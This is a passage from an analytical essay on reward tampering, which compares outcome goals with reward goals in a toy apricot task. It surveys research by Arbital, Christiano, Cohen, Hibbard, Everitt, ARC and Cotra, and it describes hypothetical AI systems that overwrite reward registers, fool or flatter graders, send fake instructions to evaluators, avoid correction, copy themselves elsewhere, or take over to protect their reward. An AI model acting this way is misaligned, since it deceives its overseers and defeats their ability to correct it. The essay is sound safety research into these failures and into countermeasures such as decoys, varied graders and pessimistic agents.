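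### Mistakes in the grading

Where the system can't reach the register, the outcome goal and the reward goal have done equally well so far because the sensors were right about every real apricot and fakes were hard to make. People and instruments also make mistakes that the system didn't cause.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a system that learns what a strawberry is from labelled examples. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. One day she slips on a banana peel while a scarf is on the pedestal, and her finger hits the button. Facts about strawberries don't explain that label, and neither do her beliefs about what a strawberry is. A hypothesis about what causes button presses can explain it by including the fact that presses are more likely when a banana peel is on the control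 room floor.

The later hypothesis also keeps whatever was right about the earlier one. Strawberries cause button presses, so the concept of "whatever gets the button pressed" covers them, while a concept of strawberries misses what happens between the pedestal and the button. Arbital concludes that a system with enough understanding will always get the most accurate model of the labels from the button concept.

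Christiano applies the same reasoning to reward in his exchange with Ngo. He describes a chain in which the system does the task, humans think it did the task, it gets high reward, and the training algorithm selects it. Since human evaluations don't perfectly track whether the system did the task, he expects plenty of training examples in which an earlier step happens without a later one, or the reverse. A system that cares only about doing the task will then score lower than one that cares about the evaluations.

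Ngo objected that raising reward by doing tasks is quite different from raising it by tampering, and that it takes a specific hypothesis to get from one to the other. Christiano answers that a system that cares only about the task would not have earned the highest reward. He thinks the open question is whether training finds the better-scoring policy, and he puts the chances that it does at about even.

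Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* similarly argues that expecting a powerful model not to do whatever scores best means claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. This is persuasive when grading errors give the reward goal a higher score than the outcome goal, but it doesn't count against the outcome goal when the two tie, because a system that supplies apricots is then already doing whatever scores best.

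According to the same appendices, better graders would not be enough. The main argument assumes that particular people always control the reward of its hypothetical model, Alex, and covers how Alex might exploit their ignorance and biases. But security holes in the process that generates the reward could also select against honesty. In the apricot task, a model could exploit such a hole by overwriting the register instead of fooling the observer.

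### Errors a system can exploit

A grading error changes the ranking of the two goals only if the system can respond to it. Suppose that the grading goes wrong in 1% of episodes, and that a wax apricot with a penalty of 2 is available. In the first row of the table, the verdict flips at random and without warning. In the other two rows, the system can recognise the affected episodes.

| What goes wrong in 1% of episodes | Outcome goal, in those episodes | Reward goal, in those episodes | Average advantage over all episodes |
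|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict flips at random | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| The sensors accept the wax apricot as well as a real one | 7 | 8 | 0.01 |
| The sensors reject real apricots and accept the wax one | −3 | 8 | 0.11 |

Random errors hurt both systems equally. Rejecting real apricots hurts the outcome goal far more than accepting wax ones, because the system spends resources on the fruit and gets nothing in return. Even then, the system with that goal loses only 0.11 points per episode on average. A loss of similar size changed what the CoinRun agents learned, so this one could matter, but the loss needed to change what a system learns may be very different for other systems and tasks.

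*The behavioral selection model* lists two ways designers can try to remove the difference: using more robust training objectives, or changing the instructions during training to ask for whatever earns reward, a technique called inoculation prompting. In the apricot task, the designers would say that a wax apricot is acceptable in these episodes. A system that follows instructions would then earn 8 without going against its designers' wishes. According to the essay, a small set of unintended habits could also make up the shortfall. For example, a system that wanted real apricots but had picked up a habit of using wax in the third kind of episode would score as well as one with the reward goal.

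### How much a mislabelled example counts

For a system that learns a concept from labels, information theory gives a way to measure the evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 labels, each saying "apricot" or "no apricot", and 1% are wrong. The outcome hypothesis is that a label reports whether there is an apricot, apart from random errors at a rate ε. For each label, this hypothesis leaves an average uncertainty of

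H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. With ε at 0.01, H is about 0.0808, so the errors cost the hypothesis about 808 bits over the whole set. Each bit halves the probability that the hypothesis gives to the labels. A rival that predicted every label with certainty would make them 2⁸⁰⁸ times as probable.

But a hypothesis about the labelling process can save these bits only if it predicts the errors. If there is a banana peel on the control room floor in 100 of the 10,000 cases, and the system can see it, the saving depends on how many of the 100 errors happen in those cases.

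| Errors that happen when the peel is there | Cost of the labelling hypothesis, in bits | Saving, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no more than chance) | 808 | 0 |
| 50 | 553 | 255 |
| 80 | 280 | 528 |
| 100 | 0 | 808 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to state the hypotheses. A common way to balance accuracy against simplicity is to add the length of each hypothesis to the number of bits needed to encode the labels under it, then choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. If describing the labelling process takes 400 more bits than describing apricots, the labelling hypothesis has the smaller total when 80 of the errors are predictable, but not when only 50 are.

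On this measure, one error in 10,000 labels adds a total penalty of less than 15 bits to the outcome hypothesis, which is the information needed to pick out one possibility from about 27,000. A learner that had to build the concepts of a control room, a floor and a banana peel from nothing would need far more bits. So Arbital's conclusion holds if only accuracy matters, but a learner that also favors simpler hypotheses may reasonably treat a rare accident as noise.

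A goal about recorded reward adds less complexity as the system learns about the world for other reasons, because the goal can refer to a detailed model of people and buttons that the system already has. Arbital warns that this could delay the problem. The AI might understand only strawberries during development and the labeller's psychology later, so the concept about the labeller would become the better explanation only after the AI had passed a high threshold of intelligence.

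More data may not help at that stage. To test whether the label depends on strawberries or on the button, the AI can press the button with no strawberry on the pedestal. The resulting positive label supports the button hypothesis. Making a convincing plastic strawberry and waiting for the labeller's verdict has a similar effect. Both experiments interfere with the labelling process from which the AI was supposed to learn what people meant.

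Arbital discusses forbidding the learned concept from depending on any model of the labeller. But the AI might still describe a strawberry by properties so complicated that together they amount to a model of what the labeller would accept. Arbital suggests that limits on complexity might prevent this, and proposes testing the idea in a toy problem with a simulated labeller that makes regular mistakes.

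Policy gradient training responds to the score rather than comparing hypotheses in this way, so an error that the system can predict but not exploit has no direct effect on which policy training favours. If the button will go off by accident whatever is on the plate, the system might predict this perfectly and gain nothing by acting differently, except saving the effort of supplying an apricot.

### Averages and worst cases

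J is an average, so an environment that makes up a tiny share of training has little influence on it. If only 0.1% of CoinRun's training levels put the coin somewhere unusual, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 points on average, and a training process that stops slightly short of the maximum may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a system can learn a proxy goal when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best available score in an environment and the score the policy gets:

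regret(π, e) = m(e) − E[R | π, e]

A policy that ignores the coin can have a regret of 10 in a level where it misses the coin, however rare such levels are. In the paper's grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods resisted proxy goals better than standard randomisation did, but didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

The change does not affect the reward goal. A capable system that pursues it earns m(e) in every environment, so its regret is always zero. The outcome goal may do worse than before. In the episodes where the sensors reject real apricots, the best available score is 8 and a system pursuing the outcome goal earns −3, so its regret is 11, compared with an average loss of 0.11. Minimising the worst regret removes proxy goals more reliably when the reward measures the outcome correctly, but it also gives full weight to grading errors, however rare.

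## Agents that infer what their reward refers to

Training can favour the reward goal in a system that has never considered where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a separate argument about what an agent believes. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that must work out its goal from its observations. A large reward is evidence that something about the world satisfied the designers, but the agent has to determine what. In this analysis, the agent can never separate the message (the reward) from the referent (whatever the designers meant the reward to be about).

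Unlike the policies in the selection argument, this agent sees its reward and keeps learning from it as it acts.

### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, which rules out errors in judging the outcome. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

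Two hypotheses explain the agent's experience equally well. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. (Cohen takes these terms from the distality problem in philosophy.) Other hypotheses equate the reward with a later signal, such as the number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program. All of them predict the same rewards as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But an agent that is sure of the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that is sure of the proximal hypothesis will try to control what the camera records.

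The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, but the agent receives 1, as the proximal hypothesis predicts.

This can overturn a strong initial belief. Suppose the agent begins 99% confident in the distal hypothesis, and each hypothesis gives its own prediction a probability of 0.999 and its rival's prediction 0.001. After one test, the odds in favour of the distal hypothesis fall from 99 to

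99 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.1

which is a probability of about 9%. A second test brings it down to about 0.01%.

The test was almost bound to favour the camera, because the reward reaches the agent through it. Whenever the box and the camera disagree, the reward matches the camera. A test that separated the camera from the wire would favour the wire for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers.

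However, the test only shows which quantity the next reward will match. A person who knew what the box was for would expect a covered camera to give a wrong reading, and wouldn't change her mind about what the designers wanted. The agent does revise its estimate of its goal, because it treats the reward as conclusive evidence of what that goal is. To treat the reward as fallible evidence, it would need some idea of when rewards are wrong, and it can't get that from the rewards alone.

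### Asking before acting

The strawberry learner in Arbital has the same problem, since pressing the button confirms that the button is what matters. The entry suggests that the agent could instead describe the possible goals in words and ask people which one they meant, before it tries any real examples. Someone who sees a good plastic strawberry through a webcam will press the button, but if she reads a description of a plastic strawberry designed to fool her, she can say she doesn't want one.

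This depends on the agent giving accurate and detailed enough descriptions. The agent also has to take her answer to be about strawberries. If it only wants to hear "yes", it can experiment with the wording of its questions just as it could experiment with the button.

Arbital also suggests conservatism, which means keeping to methods that closely resemble the training examples. If people always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the agent would buy the same brand from the same shop. It would have no reason to make plastic strawberries, though it might still not know which goal people meant.

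### Six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Before testing, it doesn't consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
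4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced one will find out how.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper, and the other two from its result to a catastrophe. An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible has a reason to stop anyone from moving the camera or switching the agent off, and it has no natural point at which to stop adding protection. If a defence against comets would cut its risk of failing to get maximum reward for the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, Cohen expects it to build the defence.

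A simple inequality shows how several of the assumptions interact. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, g the extra reward per step it could get by controlling the camera if that hypothesis is true, T the number of future steps it cares about, and c the reward it gives up by running the test. The test is worth running if

p × g × T > c

Suppose g is 0.2 and c is 1. An agent that cares about only five more steps has nothing to gain from the test, however likely it thinks the proximal hypothesis is. If it cares about a million steps, it should run the test if p exceeds five in a million.

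### Whether the agent treats reward as evidence

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training uses reward to select agents, which doesn't mean that the agents want reward. The interviewers put this objection to Cohen, and one of them compares training to breeding from the dog in a litter that is best at a trick, without the dogs ever learning that anyone is selecting them.

Cohen replies without relying on the word "reward". He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to learn what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as information about its goal. That observation has a physical form, and the agent can interfere with it. Similarly, a chatbot that takes the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success could interfere with what its microphone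 picks up.

This is a good reply for agents that have to learn new goals while they work, but it is weaker for a system that acquired its goal in training and needs no further feedback. Cohen accepts that some narrow tasks don't require an agent to reason about its goal. He also supposes that agents in experiments like CoinRun couldn't test their hypotheses in the new levels because they no longer saw the reward. He expects such agents to be less useful in some settings, but that is a prediction about which systems people will build.

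Cohen's other reply is to ask whether a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. The interviewers suggest evolution as a possible counterexample, because it selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen thinks this is because evolution is slow and works only through real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such new situations and correct the policy in advance. If so, the comparison with evolution understates how closely training could fit a system to reward, though that doesn't show that existing methods achieve this.

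### When the test is not worth running

Cohen thinks the assumption about plausibility fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. A program that can only choose chess moves would also struggle to test which hypothesis is true.

Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its initial probability. With the numbers above, a proximal hypothesis that takes 18 more bits to state is then too improbable to be worth testing for an agent that cares about a million steps. Doubling the number of steps raises the required gap by only one bit. A gap of 60 bits would be enough even if the agent cared about one reward per second for ten times the age of the universe.

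Such a gap may be hard to create, however. An agent that does useful work in the world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so Cohen expects a hypothesis about the camera to add little complexity. One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that if the designers press a button to mark them, the proximal hypothesis becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", while the distal hypothesis stays the same. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis implausible, and he would like people to investigate this. But a more general hypothesis, that reward is whatever value the learning program accepts, already covers the button without becoming more complicated.

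An agent also has less reason to test what its reward refers to if it cares only about the near future. An agent that maximises its reward over the next hour has little time to take over anything, though Cohen points out that it might break the clock that ends the hour. He has proposed sealing the agent in an enclosure with a human operator and counting only the rewards the agent receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but it would gain nothing from events outside the enclosure. This takes away the opportunity for a takeover but doesn't resolve what the reward refers to.

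Cohen himself designed an agent that violates the assumption of rational planning. It considers many models that fit its past observations reasonably well, and judges each plan by the worst result any model predicts. At least one model will predict a bad result for something the agent has never tried, such as covering the camera, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the camera alone. When every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead and learns from what happens. In theory it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. How far it can surpass the mentor depends on how pessimistic it has to be.

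The interviewers also question whether a takeover is feasible, since large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard. He thinks an agent that interfered in any way short of a takeover would soon be switched off, making this a poor way to earn long-term reward. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis but expects to lose a contest with its designers could therefore go on improving the world as they intended. Using other AI systems as guards may not help the designers much. Cohen argues that if the guards also want reward, a more capable agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them.

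### Goals about a learned model

If the agent's goal referred to the world as its model represents it, the experiment with the paper wouldn't have to change that goal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this kind of goal as a solution to the delusion box, a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent can replace its own observations with any others. An agent that maximises observed reward will use the box, because it then gets the maximum reward every time, which is more than it gets on average outside.

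Hibbard's agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, from the hidden states z in that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

If an apricot on the plate is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the utility is the probability of an apricot given the history. If the agent tapes a photograph of an apricot over the camera, the history contains both the image and the act of taping it there, so the model might put the probability of a real apricot at 0.02. Buying an apricot might raise it to 0.95, so the agent buys one. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit that the utility must depend on the entire history, because the model does.

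An agent like this may still experiment with the delusion box to learn how it works. What it learns improves its model of its sensors but does not change its goal.

Designers have to define the goal before they know what the learned model will look like. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images and recordings, which it matches to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He gives two simple examples but no general proof. A set of labelled photographs may match both "apricot" and "anything that looks like an apricot to the person who labels the photographs". The method can stop a goal about apricots from turning into a goal about images, but the designers still have to provide a specification that picks out apricots.

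Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent's model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) after it. A reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. If the reward function misinterprets certain beliefs, the agent may also be able to exploit the error by seeking situations that produce those beliefs.

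### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues also analyse current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent predicts what the world will be like under each plan and scores the prediction with the reward function it has now. If Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t, and k is the present, the sum it maximises changes from

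Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world. Suppose an agent can replace its reward program with one that always gives 10, for a penalty of 2. A standard agent expects 8 from this and 7 from supplying a real apricot, so it replaces the program. An agent that uses its present function sees that the plate will be empty and scores the replacement at 0 − 2 = −2.

Whether an agent lets its designers correct its reward function depends on how it plans. In one version of the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. An agent that considers how a new function would change its later actions will avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. This second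 design requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The method protects the reward function but not its inputs. If the program scores sensor readings, and faking each of the four sensors takes 0.5 off the total, faking them all still earns 8. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the method with rewards based on the agent's beliefs. Their results concern agents that plan with an explicit reward function, and don't change what the update reinforces in a network trained on recorded reward.

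### When the goal comes from labels

The reward function itself may have to be learned from people. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and treats what people do or tell it as evidence. It can't change the intended function, so under their assumptions the only reason it has to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. (This could still be unpleasant for the user, whom the agent might forcefully interrogate.)

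But the agent needs to know how the evidence relates to what people want. Suppose a person labels a wax apricot on the plate as correct. The designers want either real apricots or anything that looks like an apricot.

| What the agent assumes about the labeller | Probability of the label if they want real apricots | Probability if looks are enough | Odds in favour of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right 99% of the time, even about wax | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |
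| She can't tell wax from fruit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 to 1 |

With the second assumption, the agent learns nothing from fooling her, so the experiment no longer defeats itself. But the agent can't find out from the labels which assumption is right, because it never observes the intended reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers must supply the assumption. A standard one is that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, but this doesn't describe labels that the agent has tampered with. Even a perfect account of the labeller's mistakes only makes the misleading labels uninformative, so the agent must then decide between the two goals using other evidence or its initial probabilities.

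Another method doesn't require specifying how the evidence goes wrong. The agent estimates what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that. A label it obtained by making wax apricots then doesn't affect its goal. Mistakes the labeller would have made anyway still affect the goal, so the resulting function may still not be about apricots.

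Cohen raises the same problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes human behaviour and infers the goal behind it. People may have acted as they did to bring about good results, or to get recordings of human-like actions entered into the agent's computer. The recordings fit both explanations. But he thinks an agent might more readily dismiss the second as implausible from the start.

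### Looking for the reason behind a correlation

The Alignment Research Center has tried to identify the hidden cause inside a predictive model without first labelling examples of it. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes finding out why the model predicts that certain observations will occur together.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In a thought experiment, scientists can see only two sensors on the grid, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the readings.

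ARC then looks for an argument that explains the correlation by what happens inside the model. Treating every cell as independent explains none of it. But if the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and nothing blocks the glider's path, the pattern should occur on about 0.004% of steps. To judge a new case, the scientists check whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If both sensors fired for some other reason, the case doesn't count as a glider.

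Other causes will also explain a little of the correlation, including, in principle, a machine built to convince the scientists that they are seeing a glider. ARC therefore sets a threshold. It considers every argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and flags a new case if any of these arguments fails to cover it. If gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and some other pattern for the remaining 0.01%, an argument about gliders alone passes the threshold, so ARC flags a new case that the other pattern produces.

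This approach can distinguish two cases with identical sensor readings, which varying the sensors could not do. ARC expects the approach to reject an imitation strawberry made in a laboratory, even if it looks and tastes right. It would also reject an atom-for-atom copy, because the usual reason strawberries have all their properties together doesn't explain the copy.

The same strictness causes trouble with real examples that have unusual histories. A glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders, produces real gliders, but the original argument covers only those that form by chance at the start. ARC hopes to avoid flagging the gun's gliders by looking for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider rather than the process that made it. Which common cause is latest depends on where the sensors are. If two cameras view an apricot through the same mirror, the image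 in the mirror is a later common cause than the apricot.

Another risk is flagging every new case. Any new case has some feature that was rare in training, and an argument restricted to cases without that feature can explain nearly all the training data while leaving out the new case. ARC hopes to exclude such arguments because the restriction adds nothing to the explanation. It writes of the proposal to find the latest common cause that "we're just not sure if it will work".

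The approach doesn't require anyone to label which apricots are real, but it requires training data with very few successful fakes. Suppose one apparent apricot in 500 was wax and passed every test. If the wax apricots account for a matching share of the correlation, an argument about real apricots explains only 99.8% of it, below the 99.9% threshold. Any argument that meets the threshold must also cover some of the wax apricots, so the method may accept new wax ones.

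ARC aims to evaluate a proposed action by checking whether the model predicts the right observations for the normal reason. If developers used the result of this check to compute the recorded reward, a system trained on that reward could also earn it by finding actions that the check wrongly accepts.

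## Varying where and how reward is computed and delivered

According to premise 3 of the argument, varying the sensors changes what determines the reward, but the update still depends on the reward. Designers could respond by varying the reward process as well, for example by moving the register to another machine, changing who grades, or changing how verdicts are converted into updates. A system that aims at the reward would then seem to have no fixed target.

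How well this works depends on exactly what the system aims at, because "the reward signal" can refer to several things that coincide in ordinary training.

### What "the reward signal" can mean

Suppose an observer in the apricot task judges the plate and presses a button. A counter registers the press, a program copies the number into a file of training data, and the learning algorithm reads the file and calculates a weight for the update. A system could then have the goal of getting

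- a high number in one particular register, such as the counter
- a good verdict from one particular grader
- a good verdict from whoever grades the episode
- a high number in the training data
- a high value of whatever the update uses
- reinforcement, meaning that the update makes its behaviour more probable

Alex is an imaginary model in Cotra's 2022 report on AI risk, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra lists several things that "maximize reward" could mean for Alex: a high number in a datacentre, certain people entering a high number, or certain people believing that Alex is doing well. The differences matter little to her conclusion, because she expects a powerful enough system to do best on most of these readings by taking control. They matter more to designers, who can make the numbers differ during training.

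Tampering can also make the recorded reward differ from the evaluators' verdict, or the verdict differ from their opinion of the work. In the appendices to the report, Cold Takes describes a hypothetical case of each. In the first, Alex edits the evaluators' website so that pressing "thumbs down" records a thumbs up. In the second, Alex sends the evaluators fake instructions to press "thumbs up" as an attention check, so they enter a good verdict without thinking the work is good.

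The last two goals on the list favour different actions only in unusual cases. The weight in the update is the recorded reward minus a baseline, and in some algorithms the baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts earn 7 each, so all four have a weight of 0. If one attempt could sabotage the others and reduce their rewards to 3 each, the average would fall to 4 and its own weight would rise to 3, while its recorded reward stayed at 7. The update would then reinforce the sabotage. When the attempts can't affect each other, an attempt can only get a higher weight by earning more reward, so the two goals favour the same actions.

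### When there may be no reward

Ngo and Christiano's exchange includes two cases that are hard for any definition of a reward goal. In one, an AI copies itself to an outside server, and then an explosion destroys the original lab and the register. A goal about the register is now impossible to achieve. Nothing is training the copy, so there is also no number in the training data and no update. The copy could pursue the number that the update would have used if the lab still existed, but it would have to decide which graders and which algorithm to imagine.

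Christiano accepts that "reward" is ambiguous here, but doesn't think this undermines the argument, because its meaning is clear in most deployed episodes. Training can't resolve the ambiguity, because an episode without an update never changes the system. Two systems that would behave differently after the explosion can therefore earn the same reward in every training episode.

The other case is an ordinary deployed episode that the developers might never use for training. If they train on a random sample of deployed episodes, the system can aim at the reward it would get if they picked this one. This reward is also well defined for a practical reason given in Cold Takes, because developers will probably keep giving rewards during deployment, particularly when the system behaves in ways they don't want.

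### Moving the register and adding decoys

Suppose overwriting a register still has a penalty of 2, and the designers move the reward from the counter to a file. A system that knows about the move can overwrite the file and earn 10 − 2 = 8. If its goal is a high number on the counter, it overwrites the counter instead and earns −2, so of these two goals, only the reward goal fits.

Moving the register in secret can also change what a system with the reward goal does. Suppose there are two registers and the system can't tell which one the update uses. Overwriting one earns 10/2 − 2 = 3 on average, and overwriting both earns 10 − 4 = 6. Both are less than the 7 from a real apricot, so a second register is enough to make the system supply apricots. But if both registers feed into one file that the system can overwrite, overwriting it earns 10 − 2 = 8 again. The number of registers matters only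 if the system can't interfere at a point they share.

A decoy signal works in a similar way. The designers could put a large counter labelled "reward" on the wall and not use it in the update. A system that aims at whatever number it sees labelled as reward will overwrite the counter and earn −2. The decoy must sometimes differ from the recorded reward, or the two goals will earn the same. If the system can't tell which counter is the decoy, it faces the same choice as with two registers and supplies an apricot.

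### Noise and withheld rewards

Designers could add random noise to the reward, so that the update uses R′ = R + ε. If the noise averages zero whatever the system does, then

E[R′ | π, e] = E[R | π, e] + E[ε | π, e] = E[R | π, e]

Every policy keeps its average score, so the best policy stays the same and no goal stops fitting.

Noise does hide small differences. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 800 episodes of each action to tell the 8 points for overwriting from the 7 for an apricot, if the gap has to be twice its standard error. For a gap of 0.11 points, which is what the reward goal gained earlier from predictable grading errors, it takes about 66,000 episodes of each action. Noise might therefore preserve an outcome goal that scores slightly below the maximum, but it would equally hide a small advantage of real apricots over fakes.

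Withholding reward at random has even less effect. If the designers use a share q of the episodes, chosen without regard to what happened in them, and record a total reward of 0 for the rest, J becomes qJ and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The goal of "high reward if this episode is trained on" still fits, because the episodes used are a random sample of those used before.

The result is less simple if the system can influence which episodes the developers train on. Suppose normal work earns a reward of 7 and the developers train on 10% of those episodes, while misbehaviour earns 3 and they train on 90%. A system that wants to add as much reward as possible to the training data will misbehave, because its expected contribution is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from misbehaviour and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 from normal work. A system that wants high reward if the episode is trained on will work normally, because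 7 is more than 3.

Whether the update favours normal work or misbehaviour depends on the baseline. If the system currently does each half the time, the average reward in the episodes the developers use is 3.4. With this average as the baseline, normal work gets a weight of +3.6 and misbehaviour gets −0.4, so the update makes normal work more probable. With a baseline of zero, both weights are positive, and misbehaviour gains more because it appears nine times as often in those episodes. So Christiano's claim that training does not favour giving up reward to get an episode used is right for the average baseline, but not for every algorithm.

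### Different graders

Changing the grader rules out a goal about one person's verdict for the same reason that removing the camera rules out a goal about the camera. Cold Takes discusses several ways to vary the grader. Alex might answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat while people who know better judge its honesty, or it might talk to a Democrat and receive its reward from a Republican. The hope is that the graders' mistakes and biases cancel out, so that honesty is the best policy.

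In the apricot task, suppose the designers pick one of three graders at random, and each grader has a different weakness that takes 1.5 to exploit. If the system can't tell who will grade the episode, exploiting all three weaknesses earns 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so a real apricot is better. But if the system can guess the grader from small clues, it needs to exploit only one weakness, which earns 8.5. If flattery takes 2 and works on everyone, the system earns 8 by flattering, however many graders there are. Cold Takes raises both possibilities and expects flattery to be fairly universal.

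Using better graders has a different limit. The appendices describe a chain in which sixth-graders judge how honestly Alex treats third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it treats sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might learn to be honest in case someone better informed is watching. But the company can't keep finding better-informed people indefinitely, and Alex could instead behave as if the best graders the company can hire were judging every episode.

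The designers could replace people with reward models, networks trained to predict people's verdicts. A trick that fools one reward model may not fool another, so rotating them makes that kind of tampering harder. But models trained on the same people's verdicts will probably share those people's mistakes.

Developers can also change a score after the grader has given it. If an audit finds that Alex cheated, they might replace its high reward with a large negative one. This rules out the goal of getting a high initial score. Cold Takes predicts that Alex will instead aim for the reward that remains on record after all revisions.

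The update need not even use the recorded number. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a language model on several games, some of which award points for partial progress. Their update ignores those points and counts how often the model completed the game, so a system that collected points without finishing would do badly. They chose this partly to prevent the model from exploiting the points and partly because games with larger scores would otherwise have dominated training.

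### A signal that marks tampering

The second signal in Arbital's training scheme, which marks fake ways of getting reward, goes further than these because the designers want the agent to keep what it learns from the signal after they switch it off. Suppose they cancel the reward whenever the signal marks it as fake, so the agent supplies real apricots.

Later, with the signal off, the agent becomes able to bribe the observer for a penalty of 1, which earns 9. If training on recorded reward continues as before, the update will favour the bribe, so Arbital has the designers change the algorithm as well. The entry requires the agent to get better at its intended task as its options widen, so the designers can't avoid the problem by stopping all learning, which would prevent the agent from finding better ways to supply apricots. The entry also rules out giving the agent any sensor that it can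 never fool, because an agent that aimed at that sensor would appear to have solved the problem.

Several goals earn the same reward while the signal is on, but lead to different behaviour once it is off:

| Goal | While the signal is on | When bribery becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A real apricot | Supplies an apricot | Supplies an apricot |
| Reward that the signal hasn't marked as fake | Supplies an apricot | Bribes the observer |
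| Reward without interfering in the reward process | Supplies an apricot | Supplies an apricot, if it counts a bribe as interference |

Yudkowsky doubts the proposal because of the goal in the last row. He suggests that training might only teach the agent not to interfere itself, and imagines somebody else tampering with the reward button. If a visitor jams the button so that every episode earns 10, an agent that wants reward without interfering can leave the plate empty and collect the 10. An agent that wants a real apricot will still supply one and earn 7.

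Adding such visitors to the training environments would favour the wrong agent by 3 points, unless the designers had another way to tell whether there was an apricot. Yudkowsky is more hopeful about methods that would identify the apricot as the cause of the agent's observations. He still thinks the second signal is worth trying, because nobody had tested it and it is closer to what ordinary machine learning software could do.

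### Which goals survive

The table below compares the goals one change at a time. It assumes the system knows what the designers changed, and that raising the wrong number takes less effort than supplying an apricot. In the decoy column, the decoy appears on the register that the first goal is about. A signal that marks tampering has the same effect as revising the score.

| Goal | Noise or random withholding | Register moved | Grader changed | Decoy added | Score revised after grading | Update uses a new formula |
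|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high number in one register | Survives | Ruled out | Survives | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A good verdict from one grader | Survives | Survives | Ruled out | Survives | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A good verdict from whoever grades | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A high final number in the training data | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ruled out |
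| A high value of whatever the update uses | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

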